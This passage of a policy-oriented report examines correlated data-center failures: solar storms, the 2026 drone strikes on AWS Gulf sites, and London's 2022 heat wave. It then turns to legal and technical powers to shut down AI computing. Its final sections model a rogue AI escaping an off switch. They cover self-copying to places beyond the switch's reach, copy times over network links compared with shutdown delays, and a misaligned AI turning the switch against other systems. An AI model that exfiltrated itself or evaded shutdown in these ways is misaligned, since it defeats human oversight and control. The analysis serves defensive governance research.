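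Sites farther west look safer, though the evidence is thinner. In one study, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory judged that the western US and Canadian grid was not substantially at risk. It considered only transformers at the ends of lines that were longer than 150 miles and had no series capacitors, which block the storm's current, and it found relatively few such lines. Texas, which has many AI sites and its own grid, is outside the area USGS emphasizes, but Lloyd's lists the Gulf Coast as a region of higher risk.

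Separate grids help against a line fault because voltage collapse can't easily spread between them, but they offer no protection from a solar storm, which can hit several grids at once. Even so, the sites might not fail together. Viljanen notes that in the storms of 1921 and 1989 the damage came as a series of local events, each a few hundred to about a thousand kilometers across. In the simulation of 1859, however, the disturbance hits a very wide area at once. If real extreme storms behave like the simulation, a company with sites in Indiana, Ohio and Virginia could lose all three within minutes.

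### Long cables

A site that keeps its power could still lose contact with distant users if the storm damaged undersea cables. The glass fibers in these cables don't conduct the storm's currents, but the copper conductor that powers the amplifiers along their length does. In *Solar Superstorms*, a 2021 paper, Sangeetha Abdu Jyothi, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, considered long cables at high latitudes the most vulnerable, which puts links between the United States and Europe at particular risk. Land cables are less exposed because they are usually shorter. Oughton's review lists a storm in 1958, before fiber-optic cables, that disrupted transatlantic communications between Newfoundland and Scotland.

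The paper also compared where companies had put their data centers, though it predates today's large AI sites. Google's were spread more widely, including in Asia and South America, while Facebook's were more concentrated in northern regions. A wide spread helps a company keep serving users if undersea cables fail, as long as each region has its own copy of the model. It does little for a training run in a single cluster, which doesn't need those cables to get from one step to the next.

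### A blackout of hours or days

If the voltage collapsed but most transformers survived, AI companies would face something like the Spanish blackout over a larger area. Sites with working generators would run until their fuel ran out, and those without backup power would stop at once. A region-wide blackout would be harder to recover from than a local one, because grid operators would have fewer working neighboring grids to draw power from when restarting. They would have to reconnect customers in small steps, so a gigawatt data center would probably have to wait.

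Even so, the lasting setback to AI development would be small. A site that stops for three days loses 0.8 percent of its yearly computing, and checkpoints would preserve nearly all the progress of its training runs. Service to users would suffer more, since sites elsewhere have limited spare capacity to take over the work.

This outcome is the more likely one, given NERC's analysis and the survival of almost all transformers in the storms since 1989. It would be unsurprising if a few transformers also failed. In a feature about its map, USGS (2025) puts the worst-case disruption at days or weeks, far less than the years Kappenman estimates.

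### Years without transformers

The wait to replace a lost transformer depends first on whether there is a spare. Lloyd's estimated that moving and installing a spare takes from a few weeks to months. In 2013, a new transformer took 5 to 12 months to arrive from an American factory and 6 to 16 months from abroad. By mid-2025, the average wait for a large power transformer had grown to 128 weeks, or nearly two and a half years, even without a disaster, according to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. If a storm destroyed 365 transformers and factories could make 100 extra a year, the last replacement would arrive almost four years after the first.

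Where transformers are lost matters more than how many. NERC wrote that losing a few of the largest ones would rarely threaten the grid, because power can take other routes. Lloyd's warned that losing 10 to 20 could cause a long outage if they all served the same densely populated area. The Lloyd's scenario is more worrying for data centers because they also cluster.

A region that lost part of its transformer capacity might still have some power, which operators would ration. Pausing one AI training site would free as much power as cutting off hundreds of thousands of homes, and in a winter emergency governments would readily choose to pause the site. Its chips would be undamaged, but the owner would struggle to rent space for them elsewhere because so little is vacant. Moving them would take months and require a site with spare power.

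A site with its own power plant would fare much better, if its gas supply held. Colossus 2 has turbines nearby, so their power doesn't have to travel over the long transmission lines in which the storm would induce current. If such a site is also connected to the grid, its owner could use the day's warning to disconnect before the storm arrived. Companies building data centers would be in the same queue for transformers as the utilities, and a government might well divert their orders to cities without power.

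A long outage would slow AI more than a short one, mainly by slowing new training in the affected region. A rogue AI could still run in the western United States or overseas, while the people trying to stop it could be among the worst affected. Lloyd's found that the population-weighted risk of outages was highest between Washington and New York, where a long blackout would also disrupt water, fuel and hospitals.

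Utilities can influence which outcome they get. JASON recommended prioritizing transformer protection over avoiding temporary blackouts, using relays that disconnect equipment before it suffers serious damage and capacitors that block the storm's current. Lloyd's cites a price of about $100,000 per blocking capacitor, or $100 million for the 1,000 most vulnerable transformers. The total is less than a tenth of what Oughton and colleagues expect a once-in-a-century storm to cost in a day. Relays that trip early would make short blackouts somewhat more likely but long ones less likely, which would be better for almost everyone, including most data center owners. Sites without backup power are the exception because they would stop more often.

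## Disasters that hit a whole region: the Gulf in 2026 and London in 2022

War, fire and extreme heat can destroy a data center's chips and storage, which a solar storm or grid fault normally leaves intact. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and some customers permanently lost their data. In July 2022, London's hottest day on record shut down data centers belonging to Google, Oracle and a group of public hospitals within hours of each other. Some of the failed sites and machines were meant to back each other up.

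### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

All three damaged Gulf sites belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. AWS opened its Bahrain cloud region in 2019 and its Emirati one in 2022 (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). The Emirati region has three availability zones, which are groups of data centers meant to fail independently. Iran was retaliating for a joint US-Israeli military campaign (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon because the company supports the US military.

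AWS's status log, *Elevated API issues and Launch Failures* (2026), is the best record of what happened. At about 4:30 p.m. local time on Sunday, March 1, "objects" struck a data center in one Emirati zone and started a fire. The fire department cut off both the grid supply and the backup generators while it fought the fire, so backup power could not keep the site running. AWS then had to wait for permission to turn the power back on.

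At first AWS called this a localized power issue and expected to fix it within hours. It advised customers to restart their work in one of the region's other zones or in another region. About 17 hours later, a second Emirati zone lost power, and any customers who had moved there on that advice lost service again. AWS also reported trouble at a zone in Bahrain within about three minutes of reporting the second Emirati failure.

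More than a day after the first strike, AWS confirmed that drones were responsible. Fortune (2026) reported that drones hit two Emirati data centers directly and that another landed near a third site, in Bahrain, and damaged it. The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and in some places the water used to put out fires caused further damage. AWS also had to repair cooling systems and check that the buildings were safe for its staff.

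The company's estimates of the repair time kept growing:

| Date in 2026 | Emirates | Bahrain |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | first zone lost; repair expected within hours | no damage reported |
| March 2 | second zone lost; "at least a day" | first zone lost; "at least a day" |
| April | two zones still impaired | second zone lost; region offline |
| April 30 | "several months" | "several months" |
| September 15 | first zone's data unrecoverable | whole region's data unrecoverable |

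The September statements apply to data and machines that customers kept only in the first Emirati zone or only in Bahrain. AWS was still trying to recover what it could from the other two Emirati zones. One of these had worked normally in March, and AWS has not explained what happened to it since. The company promised more news about Bahrain in early 2027. In November, its log still listed Bedrock, its service for running AI models, and SageMaker, its service for building them, as disrupted in both regions.

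### Why the zones failed together

AWS places its zones far enough apart that a natural disaster at one is unlikely to affect another, but keeps them within 100 kilometers of each other, according to Briefly's *War in Iran Damages Multiple AWS Data Centers, Challenging Multi-AZ Assumptions*. The upper limit exists because many services save each change in more than one zone before confirming it. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a round trip between zones 100 kilometers apart takes at least

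200 / 200,000 = 0.001 seconds.

A backup 5,000 kilometers away, roughly the distance from the Gulf to central Europe, would take at least 0.05 seconds to respond. A database that had to wait that long for every change would be very slow.

Placing zones less than 100 kilometers apart works well against a fire or a flooded street, but not against an attacker whose drones can cross the Gulf, because every zone is within range. The attacker also chooses the targets, so the zones have a shared cause of failure even if they share no equipment.

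Suppose each zone suffers a disaster this bad once in 50 years. If the disasters were independent, the chance of losing one of the two remaining zones within a day of the first would be about

2 / (50 × 365) ≈ 1 in 9,000.

It took 17 hours in the Emirates. After a first strike, the old failure rates are almost useless for predicting the next day, and a customer should assume that the neighboring zones are in danger too.

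Losing the second zone was much worse than losing the first because of how the services were designed. S3, the AWS service in which customers store most of their files, is built to survive the complete loss of one zone, and it did so on March 1. When the second zone failed, many attempts to save or read files failed too. Customers could not start new machines anywhere in the region, although machines already running in the third zone mostly kept running. The web console and command-line tools also broke down, so customers lost some of the tools they needed to move out of the region.

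The third zone was therefore a poor fallback. Even on the first day, when only one zone was down, customers rushing to the other two had to wait longer for machines. Zones protect customers only if each has enough idle capacity to take over from another, and idle capacity is expensive, especially when it is AI chips.

Zones still protect against the failures they were designed for. On November 11, 2026, a networking fault in Tokyo mainly disrupted one of the region's three zones. Machines that were already running kept working, customers could start new ones in the other two zones, and AWS fixed the fault in under six hours.

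### Who could leave the Gulf

The strikes disrupted everyday services in the Emirates. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, an analysis for the telecoms research firm TeleGeography, lists three large banks with significant outages: Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, Emirates NBD and First Abu Dhabi Bank. The payment companies Hubpay and Alaan also had outages, as did Careem, an app for rides and food delivery. The disruption also affected customers of other technology companies that had built on AWS. The software company Red Hat, for example, told users of one of its services to recover from remote backups, ideally in Europe (Red Hat, *AWS Outage*, 2026).

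A customer's recovery time depended mostly on how it had prepared before March. A company already running in a second region only had to redirect its users. One with backups in another region could rebuild there, which takes longer. A company with all its data in the Gulf had to copy out whatever it could still reach, which was nothing if its only copy was in the first Emirati zone.

AWS reports that most customers got their operations running again in other regions. It gives no numbers or recovery times, and it has an interest in a favorable account. The claim is still plausible, especially for Bahrain, where customers had about a month between the loss of the first zone and the loss of the second. AWS had been urging them to leave since early March, and most did. The gaps between strikes, 17 hours in the Emirates and a month in Bahrain, mattered a great deal, though Christian calls the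 strikes simultaneous. Customers could use a gap to move if they understood that more strikes might follow. In the Emirates, AWS disclosed about five hours after the first strike that objects had hit the building, but it still suggested restarting in the region's other zones.

Data residency rules require certain organizations, such as banks, hospitals and government agencies, to keep their data within the country. According to Christian, these customers could not legally move to a working region abroad and had to put up with the outage. A backup in London or Frankfurt would have protected their data but exposed them to heavy fines. Christian suggests that governments may eventually have to amend the rules to allow foreign backups.

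That seems sensible, since a rule meant to protect citizens' records works badly if it leads to those records being destroyed. But Christian names no organization that the rules stopped from moving its data, and no public count exists, so the size of the problem is unclear. Regulators can grant exceptions in an emergency, but an exception granted after the strike would come too late for data whose only copy was in the first zone. A permanent exception for encrypted backups, with the keys held in the home country, would be safer.

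For AI services, the rules affect customers' data more than the model. A developer can usually copy a model to another country, but a bank may not be allowed to send its customers' records there. The developer also needs spare AI computing to run the model on, and little is available. A bank's payment system might need a few hundred servers in Frankfurt, but an AI service that loses tens of thousands of chips might not find nearly enough elsewhere.

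These obstacles would do little to hold back a rogue AI. It would have no reason to obey residency rules, and a few copies could run on a small number of chips. The drones destroyed a lot of equipment, but most of the software that had run on it was soon running elsewhere. The lasting losses fell on customers who had no copy elsewhere, including any whom the law had kept from making one. Any proposal to keep data centers open to sabotage as a deterrent has to account for the fact that a program can keep running elsewhere after the building is destroyed. A training run tied to one large cluster would be much more vulnerable, but AWS has not reported losing one in the Gulf.

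More computing is still coming to the region. Christian counts 18 cloud regions opened in the Middle East since 2018 and three more planned, and the Emirates is considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

### London's hottest day

The temperature in London reached about 40°C on July 19, 2022, the highest on record. Forecasters had warned of it for days. The heat stopped several data centers within one day, without any attack.

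The most detailed account is Google Cloud's *Multiple Cloud products experiencing elevated error rates, latencies or service unavailability* (2022). At 2:33 p.m. London time, engineers received an alert about two cooling systems in one data center. By 4:06 the building was heating up, and Google shut down 42 percent of the region's "preemptible" machines, which customers rent cheaply because Google may stop them at short notice. This reduced the heat and made room for work from the failing building. It wasn't enough, and at 6:05 engineers powered the building down to protect its equipment.

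Google's engineers had repaired the cooling by 10:13 p.m., about four hours later. They then had to restart services in a careful order, so most customers' machines began coming back only at about 4:18 a.m. Nearly everything was working by 12:28 p.m., though the last problems took longer to fix. Even a well-prepared company can need many hours to recover from a deliberate shutdown that takes minutes.

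The building held only about 35 percent of the machines in one of the region's three zones. Services running across all three should have been barely affected, but two mistakes spread the damage. Google's staff meant to steer internal traffic away from the failing zone but accidentally steered it away from all three, and took about six hours to correct the error. An outdated program for placing files had also put some customers' supposedly independent copies on storage systems that depended on the same data center. Some customers had paid for a database backup in a second zone, but 31 percent of such databases with their main copy in the failing zone could not switch over. Vertex AI Online Prediction, Google's service for getting answers from AI models, was among the affected products.

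London lost regional services after part of one zone failed. In the Emirates, storage survived the loss of a whole zone and failed only when a second zone went down. The hazard was far milder in London, but the copies there were less independent than Google believed. An owner can check for this kind of mistake by deliberately switching off a zone to see what breaks.

Two of Oracle's cooling units broke down when they had to run "above their design limits", according to a company summary quoted in ITPro's *Google and Oracle data centres hit by issues*. As the temperature rose, some servers shut down automatically to prevent damage. The outage lasted 22 hours, from 1 p.m. until 11 a.m. the next day (IT Brew (2022)).

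Hospitals suffered the worst disruption. Guy's Hospital and St Thomas' Hospital each had a data center that served as the other's backup. Both data centers failed on the same day, taking down most of the clinical systems at three hospitals. The review by Guy's and St Thomas' (2023) counts 371 affected systems, including patient records and prescriptions. Staff went back to using paper. During the main outage, planned admissions for surgery fell to 71 percent of their usual level and diagnostic tests to 68 percent. The review found one case of moderate harm to a patient and none of serious harm.

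Recovery took several weeks, compared with less than a day for most Google services. The heat had damaged disks, and few people understood how the old systems fitted together. The review also lists poor cooling, aging equipment, confused responsibilities and a slow response on the day as causes, and accepts that the trust might have predicted the double failure. The backup plan relied on two data centers in the same city without accounting for their shared weather.

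| Site | Cause | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Google, London | heat | 10 hours for most machines, 18 hours for nearly all |
| Oracle, London | heat | 22 hours |
| Guy's and St Thomas', London | heat | several weeks |
| AWS, first Emirati zone | drone strike and fire | data permanently lost |
| AWS, Bahrain | strikes on several zones | data permanently lost |

### How heat weakens many cooling systems at once

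Most data centers use chillers, which work like large refrigerators. A chiller takes heat from inside the building at a temperature *T*<sub>c</sub> and releases it outdoors at a higher temperature *T*<sub>h</sub>. With both temperatures measured from absolute zero, in kelvins, the least work it needs to move one unit of heat is

(*T*<sub>h</sub> − *T*<sub>c</sub>) / *T*<sub>c</sub>.

Suppose the chiller keeps its coolant at 15°C (288 kelvins) and its outdoor coils run 10 degrees hotter than the air. On a 25°C day the coils are at 35°C, and the minimum work per unit of heat removed is 20/288, or about 0.07. On a 40°C day the coils are at 50°C, and the minimum is 35/288, or about 0.12, which is about 75 percent more work to remove the same heat. Real chillers use several times the theoretical minimum, but their consumption also rises with the outdoor temperature. Once the motor reaches its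 limit, the chiller removes less heat.

Spare units lose capacity at the same time. Take a site that needs four chillers and has five. On a normal day, one can break without any effect on the servers. If extreme heat cuts each chiller's capacity by 20 percent, all five together provide

5 × 0.8 = 4,

exactly what the site needs, and the spare has in effect disappeared. If one of the overworked units then breaks, the remaining four provide only 3.2, and the building heats up until someone turns off a fifth of the load.

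A heat wave reduces the cooling margin of every site in a city on the same afternoon, and how many fail depends on how much margin they had. Most London data centers apparently got through the day, some because staff sprayed the air-conditioning units with hoses, according to DatacenterDynamics. A heat wave is therefore less likely to stop many sites at once than a grid collapse, which stops every site without backup power. A heat wave would be much more dangerous if many owners had designed for the same maximum temperature and the weather exceeded it by several degrees.

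AI sites have some advantages in hot weather. Liquid-cooled chips can often tolerate warmer coolant than air-cooled servers, which leaves more margin, although the heat must still leave the building. An owner can also pause training and keep serving users, as it could in a long blackout. Google did much the same with its preemptible machines, and it has since promised to look for ways to reduce a building's heat gradually instead of shutting everything down.

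Heat also strains the grids that supply the chillers. In May 2026 the US Energy Department gave PJM, whose grid serves Northern Virginia, emergency authority to cut power to data centers during unusually hot weather, as Bove (2026) reports in *This summer's heat is a live stress test for data centers*. In France, temperatures of 44.3°C forced nuclear plants to shut down. A site that switches to generators on such a day puts more demand on its cooling and its backup power at the same time.

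### How much of the world's capacity is exposed

Bove also reports the widely quoted figure that 79 percent of the world's data center capacity faces high risks from climate and weather, including heat waves. In the original study, First Street's *Climate risk in global data center markets* (2026), the 79 percent covers only sudden hazards (flood, wind and wildfire), and a separate figure of 54 percent covers heat and drought.

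First Street, a climate analytics company, took 97 data center markets, such as Virginia or London, from a list by the property firm Cushman & Wakefield and compared the hazards in each market with fixed thresholds:

| Hazard | Threshold for high risk |
|---|---|
| Flood | at least 7.5% of the area under more than 10 cm of water |
| Wind | average maximum speed of at least 55 mph |
| Heat | at least 50 days a year above 90°F (32°C) |
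| Drought | at least 15 consecutive weeks |

The study gives no comparable threshold for wildfire. Each share is the combined capacity of the markets over a threshold. For sudden hazards, the share is 86 percent in the Americas, 60 percent in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 percent in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The two global figures, 79 and 54 percent, overlap, so they can't be added together. Between 33 percent (79 + 54 − 100) and 54 percent of capacity is in both groups.

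These percentages are shares of capacity in exposed places, not chances of failure. If a market crosses the flood threshold, all its capacity counts as exposed, even a data center on a hill with strong walls, so the share of sites in serious danger is probably below 79 percent. The report also gives the world's data center capacity as about 114 megawatts, which is less than a tenth of the capacity of the largest AI site. It must mean gigawatts, and the error doesn't affect the percentages. First Street addresses the report to investors and argues that they underprice climate risk, a conclusion that benefits its own business.

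The main weakness of First Street's method is that it counts hot days in a typical year, which can't capture a rare extreme like London's in 2022. First Street uses that year's outages as its example of heat damage, yet ranks London second-lowest of the 97 markets for overall risk. London falls far short of the heat threshold because it has few days above 32°C, but data center owners there had built for mild summers. A data center in a hot city can be safer on a 40°C day because its designers expected one. The 2022 heat beat the previous British record by more than 1.5 degrees.

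Like the Uptime Institute's surveys, First Street's study doesn't measure correlated failure, because it doesn't consider whether disasters in different places would coincide. The Carolinas and Virginia rank fifth and sixth for risk, for example, and one hurricane could easily hit both. First Street does warn that a regional disaster can cut off power, water and fuel together and so disable backup systems. It cites the 2025 flooding in Texas, which damaged substations, pushed data centers onto diesel and kept repair crews away. But it doesn't estimate the chance of this happening at several sites at once. To do that, researchers would have to simulate individual storms, floods and heat waves and count how many sites each one stopped.

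Severe weather is now the leading cause of loss among the US data centers that Zurich insures, according to Bove. This is consistent with the Uptime Institute's surveys, in which power problems cause about half of outages, because insurers measure losses in money and a single storm can cost more than many failed batteries.

First Street leaves out earthquakes, so the San Francisco Bay Area, which lies across several major faults, appears among its ten safest markets. An earthquake resembles the Gulf strikes more than the London heat, since it can break buildings, power lines and fiber routes across a whole metropolitan area in under a minute. Customers would have no 17-hour gap in which to move, so only copies already in another region would help them.

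## Legal and technical powers to switch off data centers

A government may not stop a data center's computing by cutting its grid supply, because working generators can keep every chip running. Texas and the US Energy Department created or used powers over the grid supply in 2025 and 2026. Several AI researchers want governments to be able to stop the computing itself.

### Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in 2025 to protect its grid from very large new customers. By that October, such customers had asked to connect about 205 gigawatts, roughly 70 percent of it for data centers, according to the law firm McGinnis Lochridge. The queue had reached 474 gigawatts by August 2026, when Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause on new data center connections while the state audited the queue (DiGangi 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). Developers will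 probably never build much of this.

The main standards in the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) apply to new or expanded sites with more than 75 megawatts of load, and regulators may lower that threshold. Owners must disclose any backup generators that can carry at least half of a site's demand. In a shortage, the grid operator ERCOT must first use up the reserves it buys on the market, apart from those that steady the grid's frequency. It may then direct the local utility to make owners of such generators either run them or cut their sites' consumption. Owners who run their generators have fully complied and can keep computing.

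A separate clause covers firm load shed, in which utilities cut off ordinary paying customers because nothing else will balance the grid. Each utility must have a procedure, and any equipment it needs, to cut off customers that connect to the transmission grid after December 31, 2025. The clause has no 75-megawatt minimum, and the utility has to consult the customer only "to the extent feasible". Certain critical industrial customers and critical natural gas facilities are exempt. The clause does not forbid a disconnected site from running on its own generators, so it could stop computing only at sites without backup power. Microsoft's site near Atlanta, where the GPUs have no backup power, would be an example if it were in Texas.

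Air pollution rules might eventually stop data centers that keep running on generators. Senate Bill 6 does not let owners exceed emissions limits, so a site that had used up the generator hours its permit allows would have to cut its computing.

Regulators went further on July 23, 2026, when they ordered that a planned 260-megawatt AI data center next to a wind farm must be able to cut its full load within 30 minutes in a grid emergency, by physically opening a breaker if necessary, according to Utility Dive. ERCOT should give an hour's notice when it can. The regulators wanted the wind farm's power to be available to everyone else in an emergency. The developer, Crusoe, had argued that forcing the entire site offline was disproportionate because another data center there already had to cut its power use.

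Chris Talley, a co-founder of GridTracker, told Utility Dive that such sites now essentially need full backup capacity, though he called this an untested assumption. If he is right, a law that makes data centers easier to disconnect gives their owners a reason to buy power that no utility can cut off. That helps the grid and helps the data centers keep running, but it also makes them harder for outsiders to shut down.

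Texas also wants data centers to stay connected through brief faults. In July, its regulators voted 5–0 for ride-through rules that technology companies said could cost them billions of dollars (Webb, 2026, *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*). Together with Senate Bill 6, these rules should make data centers disconnect from the grid when ERCOT tells them to and otherwise stay connected. Neither the rules nor the bill affects a site that never connects to the grid, because it has no utility connection to cut.

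### The emergency orders of January 2026

Winter Storm Fern hit much of the United States in late January 2026. On January 22, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked grid operators to prepare to use backup generators at data centers and other large sites. Two days later, the Energy Department issued an order for Texas. The department's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) describes the order as a last resort, for use just before or during the most severe level of grid emergency. The department issued similar orders on January 26 for PJM, the grid that serves Northern Virginia, and for Duke Energy in the Carolinas.

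The orders were about running generators and did not require any data center to stop computing. As Fortune (2026) explains, these generators usually power only their own site. When a data center switches to them, the grid power it was using becomes available to homes and hospitals.

The Texas order also let generators exceed the pollution limits in their federal environmental permits, according to ERCOT (2026). It exempted backup generators that served critical needs, such as those at defense sites, Click2Houston (2026) reported.

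The department later called its effort "the largest demand response program in American history", but its *Energy Department Prevented Blackouts & Saved American Lives During Winter Storms* (2026) gives figures for actual use only in Florida, where about 300 megawatts of backup generation ran on February 2. That is less than 1 percent of the 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation that the department estimates exists nationwide. The users described in the document include supermarkets, but it does not name a data center.

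Still, the orders show that the federal government can quickly command private equipment at a data center. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-01* (2026) applied directly to the backup generators as well as to ERCOT. During the week of the storm, the department took just under five hours on average to issue an emergency order. But Section 202(c), the legal basis for these orders, lets the department require that electricity be generated and delivered in an emergency. Using it to shut down chips powered by their owner's diesel generators would stretch that power considerably.

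### Proposals to stop the computing

In 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which covered AI models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have needed the same ability for their customers' jobs.

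The bill left the decision to shut down a model to the developer, who would have had to write down the conditions for a shutdown in advance and consider whether one might disrupt critical infrastructure. It did not cover copies that other people had downloaded, which a developer cannot stop. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. Senate Bill 53, the AI safety law that Newsom signed a year later, has no shutdown clause.

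*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes an "Off Switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions that a legitimate authority would need to halt dangerous AI development and use worldwide, possibly for decades. The authority might be the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of countries. The switch could have several levels, differing in how long the halt lasts and which activities it covers. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that expects AI much more capable than humans to cause human extinction by default.

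Barnett and Scher want an eventual halt, but for now they mainly ask governments to build the ability to order one. This is easier to accept, because someone who thinks extinction is unlikely could still want a way to stop an AI-run cyberattack. The proposal's weakness is that nobody has designed the off switch. Barnett and Scher list its detailed design among their most important open questions, along with who should control it and whether a US president could legally halt AI development tomorrow.

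### Why they want the chips in known sites

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list the measures a halt would need and rate how ready each one is. "High" means there is no technological obstacle, "medium" means putting the measure into practice would take significant effort, and "low" means there is not even a working prototype. These are some of their ratings:

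| Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Track chip shipments through makers and distributors | High |
| Inspect data centers periodically | High |
| Monitor or restrict computing at the data center | High |
| Gather AI chips into declared data centers | Medium |
| Verify a chip's location through its own hardware | Low |
| Restrict a chip's use through its own hardware | Low |
| Monitor or restrict consumer computers | Low |

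Most measures that would work today require officials to know where the chips are. Inspectors can count the chips in a registered building and compare the total with shipping records. They can also install switches there, or measure the site's activity from outside to judge what kind of work it is doing. They can't do any of this for chips scattered through thousands of offices, so Barnett and colleagues want governments to consolidate AI chips in a small number of secure, registered data centers.

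Keeping these chips apart from other computing would also make a shutdown less harmful. Many data centers in Northern Virginia run email and banking as well as AI, so cutting power to one would interrupt all three. A government would be much quicker to switch off a building that contained only AI chips. Separation would also make inspection easier. Barnett and Scher point out that dangerous AI work uses the same infrastructure as many harmless activities and may be hard to tell apart from them.

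Consolidating AI computing into a few data centers makes it more likely that one event will disable much of it. But knowing where the sites are matters more to officials than having few of them. A hundred registered sites on several grids would need more inspectors than ten sites would, but an electronic stop order could reach them almost as easily, and a single storm or grid fault would be unlikely to stop them all.

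Countries would also have to trust each other to comply. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, ranging from security features in chips to whistleblower programs. Using several methods matters because a government that could fake a power reading might still fail to silence all its engineers.

### Copies beyond the switch

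The switch does nothing to an AI running somewhere it does not reach. Suppose the authorities can stop 95 percent of the places where a rogue AI could run, and it puts *n* copies in places chosen at random. The chance that the switch reaches all of them is

0.95<sup>*n*</sup>.

If a switch covers 95 percent of the places where an AI could run, and the AI's copies are placed at random, the chance that the switch reaches every copy is 95 percent for one copy, 60 percent for ten and 8 percent for fifty. A real rogue AI would be more likely to escape, because it would prefer places outside the switch's reach.

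Barnett and colleagues largely accept this objection. They consider it relatively straightforward to shut down an AI that is confined to data centers, but they don't know whether stopping one that has spread to personal computers is technically feasible. They propose acting earlier by protecting model files from theft, limiting the public release of dangerous models and requiring cloud companies to verify their customers' identities. A switch that stopped only 95 percent of AI computing would still be useful, because an escaped AI would have at most 5 percent left to work with, which would limit how many copies it could run and how fast.

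Copying takes time, so a fast switch can prevent some of it. Suppose a model file is 1 terabyte, or 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits, and the AI has gained full use of a link that carries 10<sup>10</sup> bits a second. One copy takes

8 × 10<sup>12</sup> / 10<sup>10</sup> = 800 seconds,

or about 13 minutes. OpenAI (November 2026), in *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The table compares that with the slower powers described above, counting only the delay that each involves:

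| Delay | Time | Copies that could leave |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's halt of one job | 35 seconds | 4% of one |
| Cutting load at the Texas wind farm site | 30 minutes | 2 |
| Issuing a federal emergency order | 5 hours | 22 |

OpenAI's system is fast enough to matter, but it works only on OpenAI's own jobs and only when the company gives the order. A company could also slow the copying by limiting the speed of its outgoing links. At 100 megabits a second, one copy would take 22 hours, long enough for staff to notice and officials to respond.

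None of these times includes the time needed to notice the problem, which could easily be longer than all the rest. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, list detection among the reasons a simple off switch may not be enough. They also describe a danger with no obvious moment to act, in which people gradually hand over so many decisions that they can no longer take them back. An off switch is a poor remedy for that because each step would look like an ordinary business decision.

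Officials would also need a way to stop a site that has backup power. Firefighters did this in the Emirates in March 2026, when they cut off both the grid supply and the generators at a burning Amazon data center. Barnett and Scher ask whether each site has several independent methods of shutdown. Cutting the fiber links would be a useful method because it isolates the AI without erasing the working memory that investigators would want to examine.

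### False alarms and misuse

Real emergencies should be rare, so even a good warning system would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one month in 1,000 contains a real emergency. A system that detects 99 percent of emergencies and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of quiet months would give about one real alarm and ten false ones in 1,000 months. Acting on every alarm would then make sense only if a stop during a real emergency prevented more than 11 times as much harm as each stop caused.

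There is a case for letting people order small stops on weak evidence. Pausing one training job for an hour costs its owner little, and engineers already stop jobs routinely to change code or data. Shutting down every AI service in a country would require far better evidence. If officials could only order a national shutdown, they would probably wait too long to do it.

A national or global switch could also be a weapon. A government might use it against a political opponent's company or a rival country, and a hacker might use it for ransom. Barnett and Scher worry that a misaligned AI could use the switch to turn off other AI systems. They respond to the fear of authoritarian control by arguing that countries would build the switch together, under a treaty with the same obligations for all, and that this is safer than one country gaining control of advanced AI and imposing a halt on everyone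 else.

That reply works against the alternative they have in mind, but not against every alternative. They rate the risk of a harmful and lasting concentration of power as high if the US government races to control AI, and as medium with an Off Switch and a halt. They also rate it as medium under today's light regulation. So by their estimate the switch does not reduce this risk below its present level, and the case for it has to depend on the other dangers it would reduce.

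Splitting control among several people helps prevent both misuse and delay. Suppose a stop requires three of five keyholders, each of whom has a 5 percent chance of being corrupt and a 90 percent chance of being reachable in an emergency. The chance that at least three are corrupt is about 0.1 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single keyholder. The chance of reaching at least three is about 99 percent, compared with 90 percent for a single keyholder. These figures assume that the keyholders are independent. If all five work for the same president or live in the same blacked-out city, the advantage mostly disappears.

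### Could society bear the stop?

People will hesitate to use a switch that would hurt them badly. Barnett and Scher compare their proposal to the treaties that banned biological weapons and phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but they admit that those technologies had modest short-term benefits. AI is likely to be extremely valuable to companies and armies well before the point where Barnett and Scher think its development must stop.

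The harm from a shutdown depends on whether it stops the training of AI models or their use. Users would hardly notice if developers paused all training for a week, because existing models would keep working. Barnett and colleagues treat restrictions on training and on use separately, and note that restricting training would come too late if a dangerous model already existed. Authorities would then have to interrupt a service that hospitals, banks and power companies might be using every minute.

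When a group of London hospitals lost both its data centers in July 2022, staff went back to paper, and the hospital trust's review found no serious harm to patients. That is fairly reassuring about an outage at one group of hospitals while others in the city were still working, but much less so about a shutdown that affects every hospital and its suppliers. The London staff also still knew how to work on paper, while people who have relied on an AI system for ten years may have lost the skills to work without it.

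A society can prepare for AI shutdowns. A hospital could keep a simpler program on its own computers, or practice working without AI for an hour every few months. Practice would reveal hidden dependencies, much as London's heat wave revealed that some of Google's backup copies relied on the same building. Barnett and colleagues also recommend fail-safe mechanisms for stock markets, power grids and supply chains, so that problems in AI systems do not spread through them. These measures are meant to keep essential services running, but they also make AI easier to interrupt, because officials can stop an AI service sooner if its users can manage without it.

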